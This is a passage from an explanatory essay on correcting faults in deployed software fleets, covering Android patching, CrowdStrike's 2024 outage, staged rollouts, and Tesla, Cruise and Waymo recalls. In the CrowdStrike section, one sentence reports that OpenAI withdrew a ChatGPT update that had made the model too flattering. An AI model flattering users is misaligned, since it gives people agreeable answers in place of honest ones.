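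Alchian's mechanism should have worked against the slow manufacturers, but customers could not see which phones would receive updates. Thomas and colleagues compared this to a used-car market where only sellers know which cars are bad. They proposed a public score out of ten to help buyers choose. LG scored highest among the manufacturers, at 3.97, and Walton lowest, at 0.27.

Manufacturers turned Google's 28 versions of Android into 1,270, which they had to patch separately, but the versions still shared code with the same vulnerabilities. This kind of variation delays fixes without preventing a flaw from affecting many devices.

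Chrome is among the most exposed software on an Android device, and Google can now update it without waiting for the device's manufacturer because it is a separate app. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*, Chrome for Android normally gets the same security fixes as the matching desktop release. On iPhones, Chrome has to use Apple's browser engine, so Google usually depends on Apple to fix flaws in the engine.

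The number of vulnerabilities that need prompt patching has also grown. The security software company CrowdStrike counted 415 vulnerabilities fixed in Microsoft's monthly patches for August 2026, 972 for September, 1,413 for October and 1,252 for November. One employee who spent an hour examining each of October's fixes would need 35 weeks. Few organisations use every product involved, but hardly any could examine all the fixes they need each month, so most have to trust the supplier.

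### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's customers trusted it to change their computers quickly. Its Falcon sensor watches for signs of attack and runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage grounded flights and closed businesses. The firm Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion, according to The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024).

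CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It sent new versions of the sensor to its own computers first, then to early adopters, and then to everyone, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small files that specified what behaviour the sensor should look for. It regarded these files as configuration data, not code, and released them without a staged rollout.

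The faulty file concerned named pipes, which are channels that programs on a computer use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake from that February:

1. CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and in the first four releases for this feature, CrowdStrike put a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor had no need to look up the missing value.
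3. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more sets of instructions. One of them specified a particular pattern for the twenty-first field.
4. A checking program, the Content Validator, passed the file because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
5. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

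The sensor did not check whether the list was long enough. In an ordinary application, such a mistake usually crashes only that application, but Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart in the same way. Security companies accept this risk because running in the kernel lets their products monitor the whole system and start early, and makes them harder for attackers to disable.

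The validator missed the mistake because it relied on the same wrong definition as the people who wrote the file. Loading the file into a real sensor would have exposed the mistake, but CrowdStrike did not do this for every new file. The company also relied on the fact that the previous four releases had worked, some of them for months and on a very large fleet. But none of those releases had made the sensor read the twenty-first field, so there had been no successful trials of that operation.

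Microsoft's certification programme, an outside check on the sensor, had the same gap. CrowdStrike submitted each new version for testing along with the latest configuration files, but files it wrote later could change what the sensor did without going through certification.

### Repairing computers that could not stay online

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, which was very fast compared with the response to the Boeing 737 MAX. Computers that were switched off throughout those 78 minutes were safe, but any that had already received the file kept it on disk and read it again after restarting. Hetzner (2024) described the result as an endless loop of crashes.

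The good version was available to download, but many computers crashed before they could get it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart their computers and, if possible, plug in a network cable, because a wired connection starts sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file. An encrypted disk might also require a recovery key. For a virtual server, technicians could detach its disk, connect it to a working server and delete the file there.

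Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) offered a tool that automated the deletion, but someone still had to start each computer from a special drive and perhaps type in the key. If half of the 8.5 million machines each needed 15 minutes of work, the total would be more than a million hours. Microsoft (2024) assigned over 5,000 support engineers to the recovery.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced automated repair techniques on July 22. More than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were online by July 24, and about 99 percent by July 29, which was within normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the repair look faster than it was. For example, if Falcon had been running on 17 million Windows machines and half had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that about 6 percent of the crashed machines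 were still down after five days.

A rollback works only if the operator can still reach the copies. In April 2025, OpenAI could withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering because the model ran on its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own machines. If a fault cuts off the update channel, detecting it quickly prevents further damage but does little for the copies already affected.

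### What a staged rollout can catch

Engineers often call the first small group in a staged rollout a canary. They watch it for crashes and other problems before moving on to a larger group. They also need to count the computers that stop sending data, since a computer that cannot stay online has no way to report its crash.

Suppose an operator has a fleet of 8.5 million computers and holds each stage of a rollout for an hour. The table compares an update that crashes every machine with an update that causes one crash per million hours of use.

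| Share of the fleet | Machines | Crashes if every machine fails | Expected crashes at one per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,500 | 8,500 | 0.0085 |
| 1% | 85,000 | Release already stopped | 0.085 |
| 10% | 850,000 | Release already stopped | 0.85 |
| 100% | 8.5 million | Release already stopped | 8.5 |

A universal fault, one that affects every machine, would show up in the first stage, and the other 99.9 percent of the fleet would be spared. It would show up just as clearly in a canary group of a hundred machines. CrowdStrike's fault was nearly universal, because the sensor crashed at the next notification about named pipes.

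The rare fault has a 39 percent chance of causing no crashes in the first three stages. If engineers need five reports to recognise a pattern, the fault has a more than 99 percent chance of reaching everyone. Ordinary crashes make it even harder to find. If computers crash for other reasons once every 10,000 hours, the full fleet has 850 ordinary crashes an hour. Under the earlier rule of three standard deviations, engineers would need more than four days to notice the additional 8.5 crashes an hour caused by the fault.

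A fault is much easier to find if the crashes it causes leave a distinctive trace. Microsoft identified the crashes caused by CrowdStrike's mistake from the pattern they left in crash reports. Engineers may need only one or two such reports to find the cause. Silent faults, such as a sensor that fails to notice a particular attack, leave no crash report.

The first group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. If unusual equipment causes a fault in one computer in 10,000, a random sample of 8,500 has a 43 percent chance of including none of the affected computers. Volunteers and the company's own staff may be worse than a random sample, because their computers may differ systematically from those in a hospital. Chrome's method in 2009 was closer to a random sample, since Google's servers offered each new release with a probability that Google set.

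Waiting does not expose a fault that nothing has triggered yet. CrowdStrike normally released new versions of the sensor in stages, but this did not reveal the missing input in the version that became generally available on February 28. The fault then lay dormant for almost five months. Releasing the July file in stages would have limited the damage.

### The price of waiting

Staging an update delays protection for most of the fleet. CrowdStrike defended rapid updates by saying that attackers move quickly and its sensors have to keep up. An attack that spreads in an hour could do its damage while engineers are still watching the first group of machines to get the update.

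Suppose attackers are breaking into 1,000 of the 8.5 million computers every hour, and an update would stop them. Under the schedule in the table, most computers wait three hours for the update, and attackers break into about 2,900 in the meantime. If a break-in and a crash are equally harmful, the delay is worthwhile if at least one update in 2,900 would crash the whole fleet. If a break-in is ten times as harmful as a crash, the threshold rises to one in 290.

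With a single 15-minute stage, attackers would break into far fewer computers, about 250, while the rest waited for the update. If a break-in and a crash count as equally bad, that delay is worthwhile even if only one update in 34,000 would crash everything. The operator would catch fewer of the rarer faults, but it would avoid the worst outcome. CrowdStrike's need for speed was therefore a weak reason to skip the first stage rather than keep it short.

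Most updates do not stop an attack already in progress, so delaying them usually does less harm than delaying one that does. The operator could therefore use longer rollout stages for routine changes and shorter ones for emergencies. But engineers have the least time to test in an emergency, and a hurried update is more likely to contain a mistake.

### Changes at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. To limit the spread of any future mistake, it started releasing configuration files in stages, with time between them to examine the results.

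CrowdStrike also updated its sensor to detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to safe mode without human help, according to the company's *One Year Later* (2025). This may prove as valuable as staging, because it shortens the repair when a bad update gets through.

Customers can now schedule configuration updates separately for test computers, workstations and critical systems, or stay on a particular version. A hospital might update its office computers before those in its operating theatres. But a customer that stays on one version too long will be without fixes that are already available, much as Opera users were in 2009.

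In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced that members of its programme for security vendors would have to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also introduced quick machine recovery, which can deliver a fix to a computer that no longer starts normally and would have been useful in July 2024. Microsoft turned this feature on by default for home editions of Windows 11, but let administrators decide whether to use it on the professional and enterprise editions that large organisations use.

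The larger project is to move security products out of the kernel, so that a faulty one can crash and restart while Windows keeps running. Experts quoted by Channel Dive in March 2026 warned that a product outside the kernel may detect a malicious program only after it has started, and may be easier for attackers to disable. Microsoft made the new platform generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, although the article had suggested that customers might wait years for results. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes the platform as reducing reliance on the kernel, so some products may keep components there. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) reports dates connected with the change for ESET, Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender.

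Microsoft's new role gives security companies an outside check that CrowdStrike's configuration files lacked. Microsoft also competes with those companies, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are and whom they burden. If rival products all come to depend on the same Microsoft platform, a fault in it could disable them all at once.

### Computers without Falcon

The file was only for Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software, so it did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that used a different security product. More than 99 percent of the world's Windows machines were unaffected. Having several competing security companies limited the damage, whereas having 59 airlines gave little protection against the fault that all 737 MAX planes shared.

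Running a slightly older version of the same product gave much less protection. Customers could delay updates to the sensor program, but the file of faulty instructions arrived separately, so they could still receive it unless their sensor version predated February's release.

The outage could also harm organisations that used other products. A company's own computers might work normally while its staff were stranded at an airport or its bank could not process its payments. Falcon ran on a small share of computers, but many of them were in businesses that others depended on. An organisation could reduce this risk by asking which security software its main suppliers used, or by choosing two suppliers that did not share it. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that Microsoft and the security companies agreed at a summit in September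 2024 that customers benefit from having a choice of products.

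## Tesla and Cruise: software recalls and outside checks

In the United States, a recall is a legal procedure as well as a repair. A carmaker that decides one of its cars has a safety defect must report it within five working days to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must also notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. Some recalls require a mechanic to replace a part. In a software recall, the carmaker changes a program instead, and Tesla usually sends the new version over the air. This differs from an ordinary update because the carmaker must publicly admit a defect and report it to NHTSA. Elon Musk has nonetheless called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

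Software recalls usually reach more cars, as Tesla's figures show in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and the agency's reports on recalls 25V092, 24V376, 24V967 and 25V170.

| Tesla recall | Remedy | Cars | Fixed by the third quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power steering | Software | 376,241 | 99.8% |
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 97.6% |
| Seat belt warning | Software | 125,233 | 85.2% |
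| Air bag that may tear | Workshop | 487 | 56.9% |
| Trim panel that may detach | Workshop | 46,096 | 46.0% |

The power steering figure is so high partly because the repair began before the recall. Tesla started sending out the update in October 2023 and filed the recall in February 2025, according to BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*. Most of the cars therefore had the update long before their owners received a recall notice.

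### How Tesla learns from its customers' cars

Tesla's cars record far more video than the company could upload or study, so its engineers collect clips of only particular kinds of events. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said at a conference in June 2021 that the engineers had written 221 triggers, conditions that make a car save a short clip and send it to Tesla. One trigger might be a disagreement between the camera and the radar, and another might be an object that the software detects in one frame and loses in the next.

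Tesla then labels the objects in the clips, partly by computer. Labelling objects afterwards is easier than identifying them on the road, because the labelling program can use later frames to identify an uncertain shape. The engineers train a new neural network on the labelled clips and run it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions but does not control anything. They use its mistakes to decide which clips to collect next. Karpathy's team had gone through this cycle seven times and collected about a million clips.

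Tesla did that work so it could drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Karpathy showed examples in which the old system slowed for a bridge and the new one did not. But after the change, owners began complaining that their cars braked on the open highway for no visible reason, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the move away from radar. Tesla had tested the new network on a large fleet and still released a version that troubled thousands of drivers.

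The same case shows how much a central operator can see. Tesla had 25,731 reports of the problem, while NHTSA had received 1,182 directly. Tesla released two updates to address it in February and March 2022, around the time that NHTSA opened an inquiry. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Such a large fall suggests that the updates helped, though some owners may have stopped complaining. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the inquiry in June 2026 without a recall.

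Tesla's crash data is less complete. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the company largely receives crash data only when an air bag or another explosive safety device goes off, and only if the car's antenna survives and has a signal. Air bags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. If Tesla received data on 18 percent of the crashes that a fault caused, engineers who needed five reports would have to wait for about 28 crashes.

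### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas using it encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use.

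NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident when turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

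In 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. In the crashes where they could determine what the driver did, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. More telemetry of the same kind would not have exposed the fault, because the checks measured attention wrongly. NHTSA found better evidence by asking other carmakers about their systems and testing their cars. When a driver nudged the steering wheel in a competitor's car, the lane-keeping paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry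 outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that did so much of the driving.

Investigators could compare Autopilot with other companies' different designs. The agency did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, because most of those companies depended on customers to report crashes.

### The December 2023 update

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, going back to 2012. In its recall report, Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy and several doubts about it.

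| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that the steering had switched off | An option that makes a tug on the wheel cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers could turn it off again |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers could still use it there |
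| Drivers stopped attending just after starting Autopilot | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | Took effect only after repeated lapses |
| Warnings were hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla delivered the update quickly. By the first quarterly report, for early 2024, it had reached 89.7 percent of the cars, and by the end of 2025, 98.8 percent. But the recall came 28 months after the investigation opened. The over-the-air link shortened only the last stage of the repair. For most of that time, the company and the regulator were establishing whether there was a defect.

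A remedy's benefit is the share of cars it reaches multiplied by the share of crashes it prevents in those cars. An update that reaches 98 percent of cars and prevents a tenth of their crashes reduces total crashes by 9.8 percent. A workshop repair that reaches only 57 percent of cars but prevents nine tenths of their crashes reduces the total by about 51 percent. NHTSA's quarterly reports give the share of cars reached but not the share of crashes prevented.

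### Crashes in updated cars

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and early test results as reasons. The agency had found 20 such crashes across all three of the earlier groups. In tests with the cabin camera covered, it could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

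Fortune (2024) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The tests support this criticism better than the crash counts do. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the three groups, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall work out to about four or five a month. The drop could mean the update prevented many crashes, but the later count was preliminary, covered only cars that already had the update, and may have missed crashes that Tesla had not yet reported.

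A fair test would compare crashes per mile in cars with and without the update. Tesla's rollout created something close to an experiment because both kinds of car were on the road in large numbers for several weeks, although owners who install updates promptly may also drive differently. NHTSA asked for the figures needed for this comparison, including weekly Autopilot mileage in each group. It also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes.

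Tesla sent NHTSA its first answers on July 1, 2024, and asked the agency to keep all of them confidential, so NHTSA released no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). The agency gave Tesla until August 28 to finish because it had changed its file-upload system (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). The inquiry was still open in the autumn of 2025, by which time almost every car had the update. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion since then.

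Outsiders also depend on Tesla for news of individual crashes. Since 2021, carmakers have had to tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. It reported one fatal crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was later investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assistance system, could tell when glare or fog had blinded its cameras.

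The public may learn little even from a prompt report. A woman died in April 2025 when her Model Y left a Missouri highway and hit a guardrail. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a filing in which Tesla reported that a driver-assistance system was in use but blacked out the description of what happened. The 30-second rule also covers systems that switch off before impact, so the filing does not establish that the car was steering itself when it left the road.

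### Faults that Tesla fixed without a recall order

Tesla can reply that regulators mainly see disputed cases, while its engineers find and fix many faults that never become disputes. The best example is a hood that could fly open while the car was moving. In March 2024, Tesla began investigating complaints from owners in China and traced them to a latch switch that failed to detect an open hood. That July it recalled about 1.85 million cars in the United States, though it knew of only three possible cases there. A software update now warns the driver, and it had reached 99.3 percent of the recalled cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). A separate American importer with only the three U.S. complaints might have waited much longer to issue a recall.

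Other examples are weaker because the regulator was already investigating. Tesla issued six updates to Smart Summon, which drives a car across a parking lot to its owner, after NHTSA opened an inquiry in January 2025. The agency counted 159 incidents, none causing injuries, among millions of uses and closed the inquiry without a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. The power steering update of October 2023 also came after NHTSA opened an inquiry, which it closed in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Tesla may have been working on these fixes anyway. It is hard to know how many faults an operator corrects unprompted, since an unannounced correction leaves little public record.

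Requiring a recall for every safety improvement could discourage Tesla from making improvements. In 2021 the company updated Autopilot to help it detect emergency lights at night, and NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety*. If an improvement may count as an admission that the old version was defective, lawyers have a reason to delay it. But NHTSA was already investigating Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. If a carmaker could avoid a recall by changing the software first, the regulator might never learn how serious the old fault was or whether the change had fixed it.

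The carmaker usually decides first whether a fault is a safety defect. Carscoops' *Tesla Spent Two Years Calling Its Headlights Harmless* (2026) reports another disagreement that ended in a recall. NHTSA can overrule a company, but the process is slow. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains that if the agency finds a defect and Tesla declines to act, a panel considers whether to force a recall.

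### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had even fuller information about its fleet because it owned and operated every car. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her and stopped on top of her.

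The Cruise car then started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, and it usually responded to minor collisions by pulling out of traffic. That response is sensible after a minor collision, but here the mistake was to pull over without knowing where the woman was. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent, who examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of them.

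Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in early November. The new version would keep a car stopped after a crash like this one. The company estimated that the old software could have caused a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles. At those rates, the fleet had a 5 to 39 percent chance of having at least one such crash by then, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the software didn't have this fault.

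Cruise was able to identify the fault from a single crash because it had video and data from the car, and its engineers had a remedy ready in five weeks. The company's failure was in what it told people outside the company.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning. Cruise staff planned to rely on the full video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection seems to have interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging began, and its first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

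California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later.

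Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services.

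### The price of admitting a fault

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was probably not the only cause. But within three months of the crash, Cruise had lost its permits, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff, and it never resumed its driverless taxi service.

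An operator that thinks only of its own costs will compare two of them. Admitting a fault costs some amount C in repairs, lawsuits and lost sales. Hiding it costs a larger amount L, but only if someone finds out, which has probability p. Hiding looks cheaper whenever

pL < C.

For Cruise, L turned out to be very large, so the company would have done better to be candid. A $2 million fine would hardly have changed the calculation, but a regulator's power to take the cars off the road could have.

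Telemetry helps the operator discover its own faults, but it does not increase p unless someone outside can also see the data. The DMV discovered Cruise's omission by comparing information with another agency that knew what had happened. The public cannot judge Tesla's Autopilot remedy this way because Tesla's answers to NHTSA are confidential. Airlines are more willing to share near misses they could otherwise keep to themselves if the reports are confidential. That is a weaker argument for hiding Tesla's mileage and crash figures, since NHTSA can already compel the company to provide them.

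The DMV could also act against Cruise without ending robotaxi service in San Francisco, because Waymo ran different software there and kept carrying passengers. Similarly, airlines could keep flying the Airbus A320 when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Waymo's software was not necessarily better, and Waymo has since had recalls too.

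## Waymo's school bus and freeway fixes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is close to a pure case of central correction because it owns all its cars, writes the software that drives them, and can study records from the whole fleet. It doesn't have to wait for customers to accept an update or ask competitors for part of the data.

Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that injure someone, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company compares crashes on its driverless miles with human benchmarks that it considers statistically comparable. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 Waymo claimed a 13-fold reduction (about 92 percent) in crashes that cause serious injury or worse, and put its mileage at more than 170 million. That mileage was out of date, since the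 total had passed 220 million by the end of March.

The benchmark is the weakest part of such a comparison, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. If the benchmark included more dangerous roads than the cars use, they would look safer than they are. But a 95 percent reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of 20, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

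A low crash rate is a poor guide to faults that have not yet caused a crash. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes dozens of times. The company reported no collisions from the school bus fault that prompted a recall, or from its cars entering closed lanes in autumn 2026.

### An update that sent cars past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's side. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why Waymo's cars sometimes drove on. Their software already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software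 could wrongly calculate that a car stopping for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would then drive on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, so engineers who tested only those features or only the new predictions might have found nothing wrong.

The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected this, although the car received no citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update on October 30, and the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known event.

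NHTSA had much less information. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of one media report from Atlanta. On September 22, a Waymo there had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to students who were getting off. It is unclear whether this was the event that Waymo's monitoring found that day. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that other incidents were likely. NHTSA was right, as Waymo later linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14.

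From mid-September to mid-November, the fleet drove about 18 million miles and received roughly two citations for every three million miles. A staged rollout could easily miss a fault that rare. If a tenth of the fleet had run the new version for four weeks before the rest, that tenth would have had a 59 percent chance of receiving no citations. By the detection formula, the whole fleet would receive five citations in a little under four weeks, which fits with engineers finding the fault in October.

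Waymo might have ended the violations sooner by rolling back the August release, which had introduced the fault. Its filing does not mention this option. A rollback would also have removed any improvements in the release, and Waymo had to connect the violations to the release before considering one.

### Austin's bus cameras

School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo's data or bystanders' videos. By November 24, 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and had asked the company to stop driving while students travel to and from school.

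That day the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It decided on a recall on December 2, when every car already had the update, so the recall created a public record of the fault but didn't change the cars.

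Waymo announced the recall on December 5, 18 days after the update reached the last car. The fleet would have driven about five million miles in that time. Even with no citations over that distance, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the citation rate at about 0.6 per million miles, slightly below the earlier rate of 0.67. To be confident that the update had cut the rate by 90%, Waymo would have needed about 45 million miles without a citation, or more than five months of driving at that pace.

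The district told Reuters about another violation on December 1, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's count of violations at 20 in early January, and Education Week (2026) put it at 23 later that month.

Still, the update seems to have helped. If all 19 earlier violations came after the August release reached most of the fleet, Austin averaged nearly two a week until November 24. It had four in the next two months, or about one every two weeks. School holidays explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

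The best-documented violation happened on January 12, 2026, and had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

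The car had stopped correctly, so the November update, which removed one reason for driving on, may have worked as intended. The agent then gave the car a different reason to drive on.

Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a bus, much like the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz described. If each agent wrongly approved a pass once in 50 times, two independent agents would both do so once in 2,500. Two people looking at the same camera image would probably share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Cars would also wait slightly longer.

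Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo moved and one behind it. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. If they do it often enough, Waymo's cars may have been safer around school buses than the average driver, even with the fault. That is a fair point about total risk but a weak defence of a recurring error, because Waymo can change its whole fleet's behaviour within weeks and nobody can do that with human drivers.

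The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. The board was still investigating the school bus violations in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

NHTSA opened its own inquiry into the remedy on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. The period after the update was also longer, so this does not prove that the update failed. The fault had been widespread for about nine weeks before every car had the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, so violations may have continued for up to 19 weeks after that installation was complete. An update that halved the weekly rate could still leave slightly more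 than half of the violations in the later period. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate because NHTSA marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such entries occurred on April 19. Waymo describes these events and its response in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. The American Bazaar says the restriction was in Phoenix.

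Waymo's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had a similar problem a month later. On May 18, seven of them made the same error from a shared cause (a common-mode failure), driving between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

The immediate causes in Phoenix and the Bay Area were probably different. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for planned closures, so better information about road authorities' schedules could help. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. A schedule of closures would do little to stop a car from steering between the cones to avoid another hazard.

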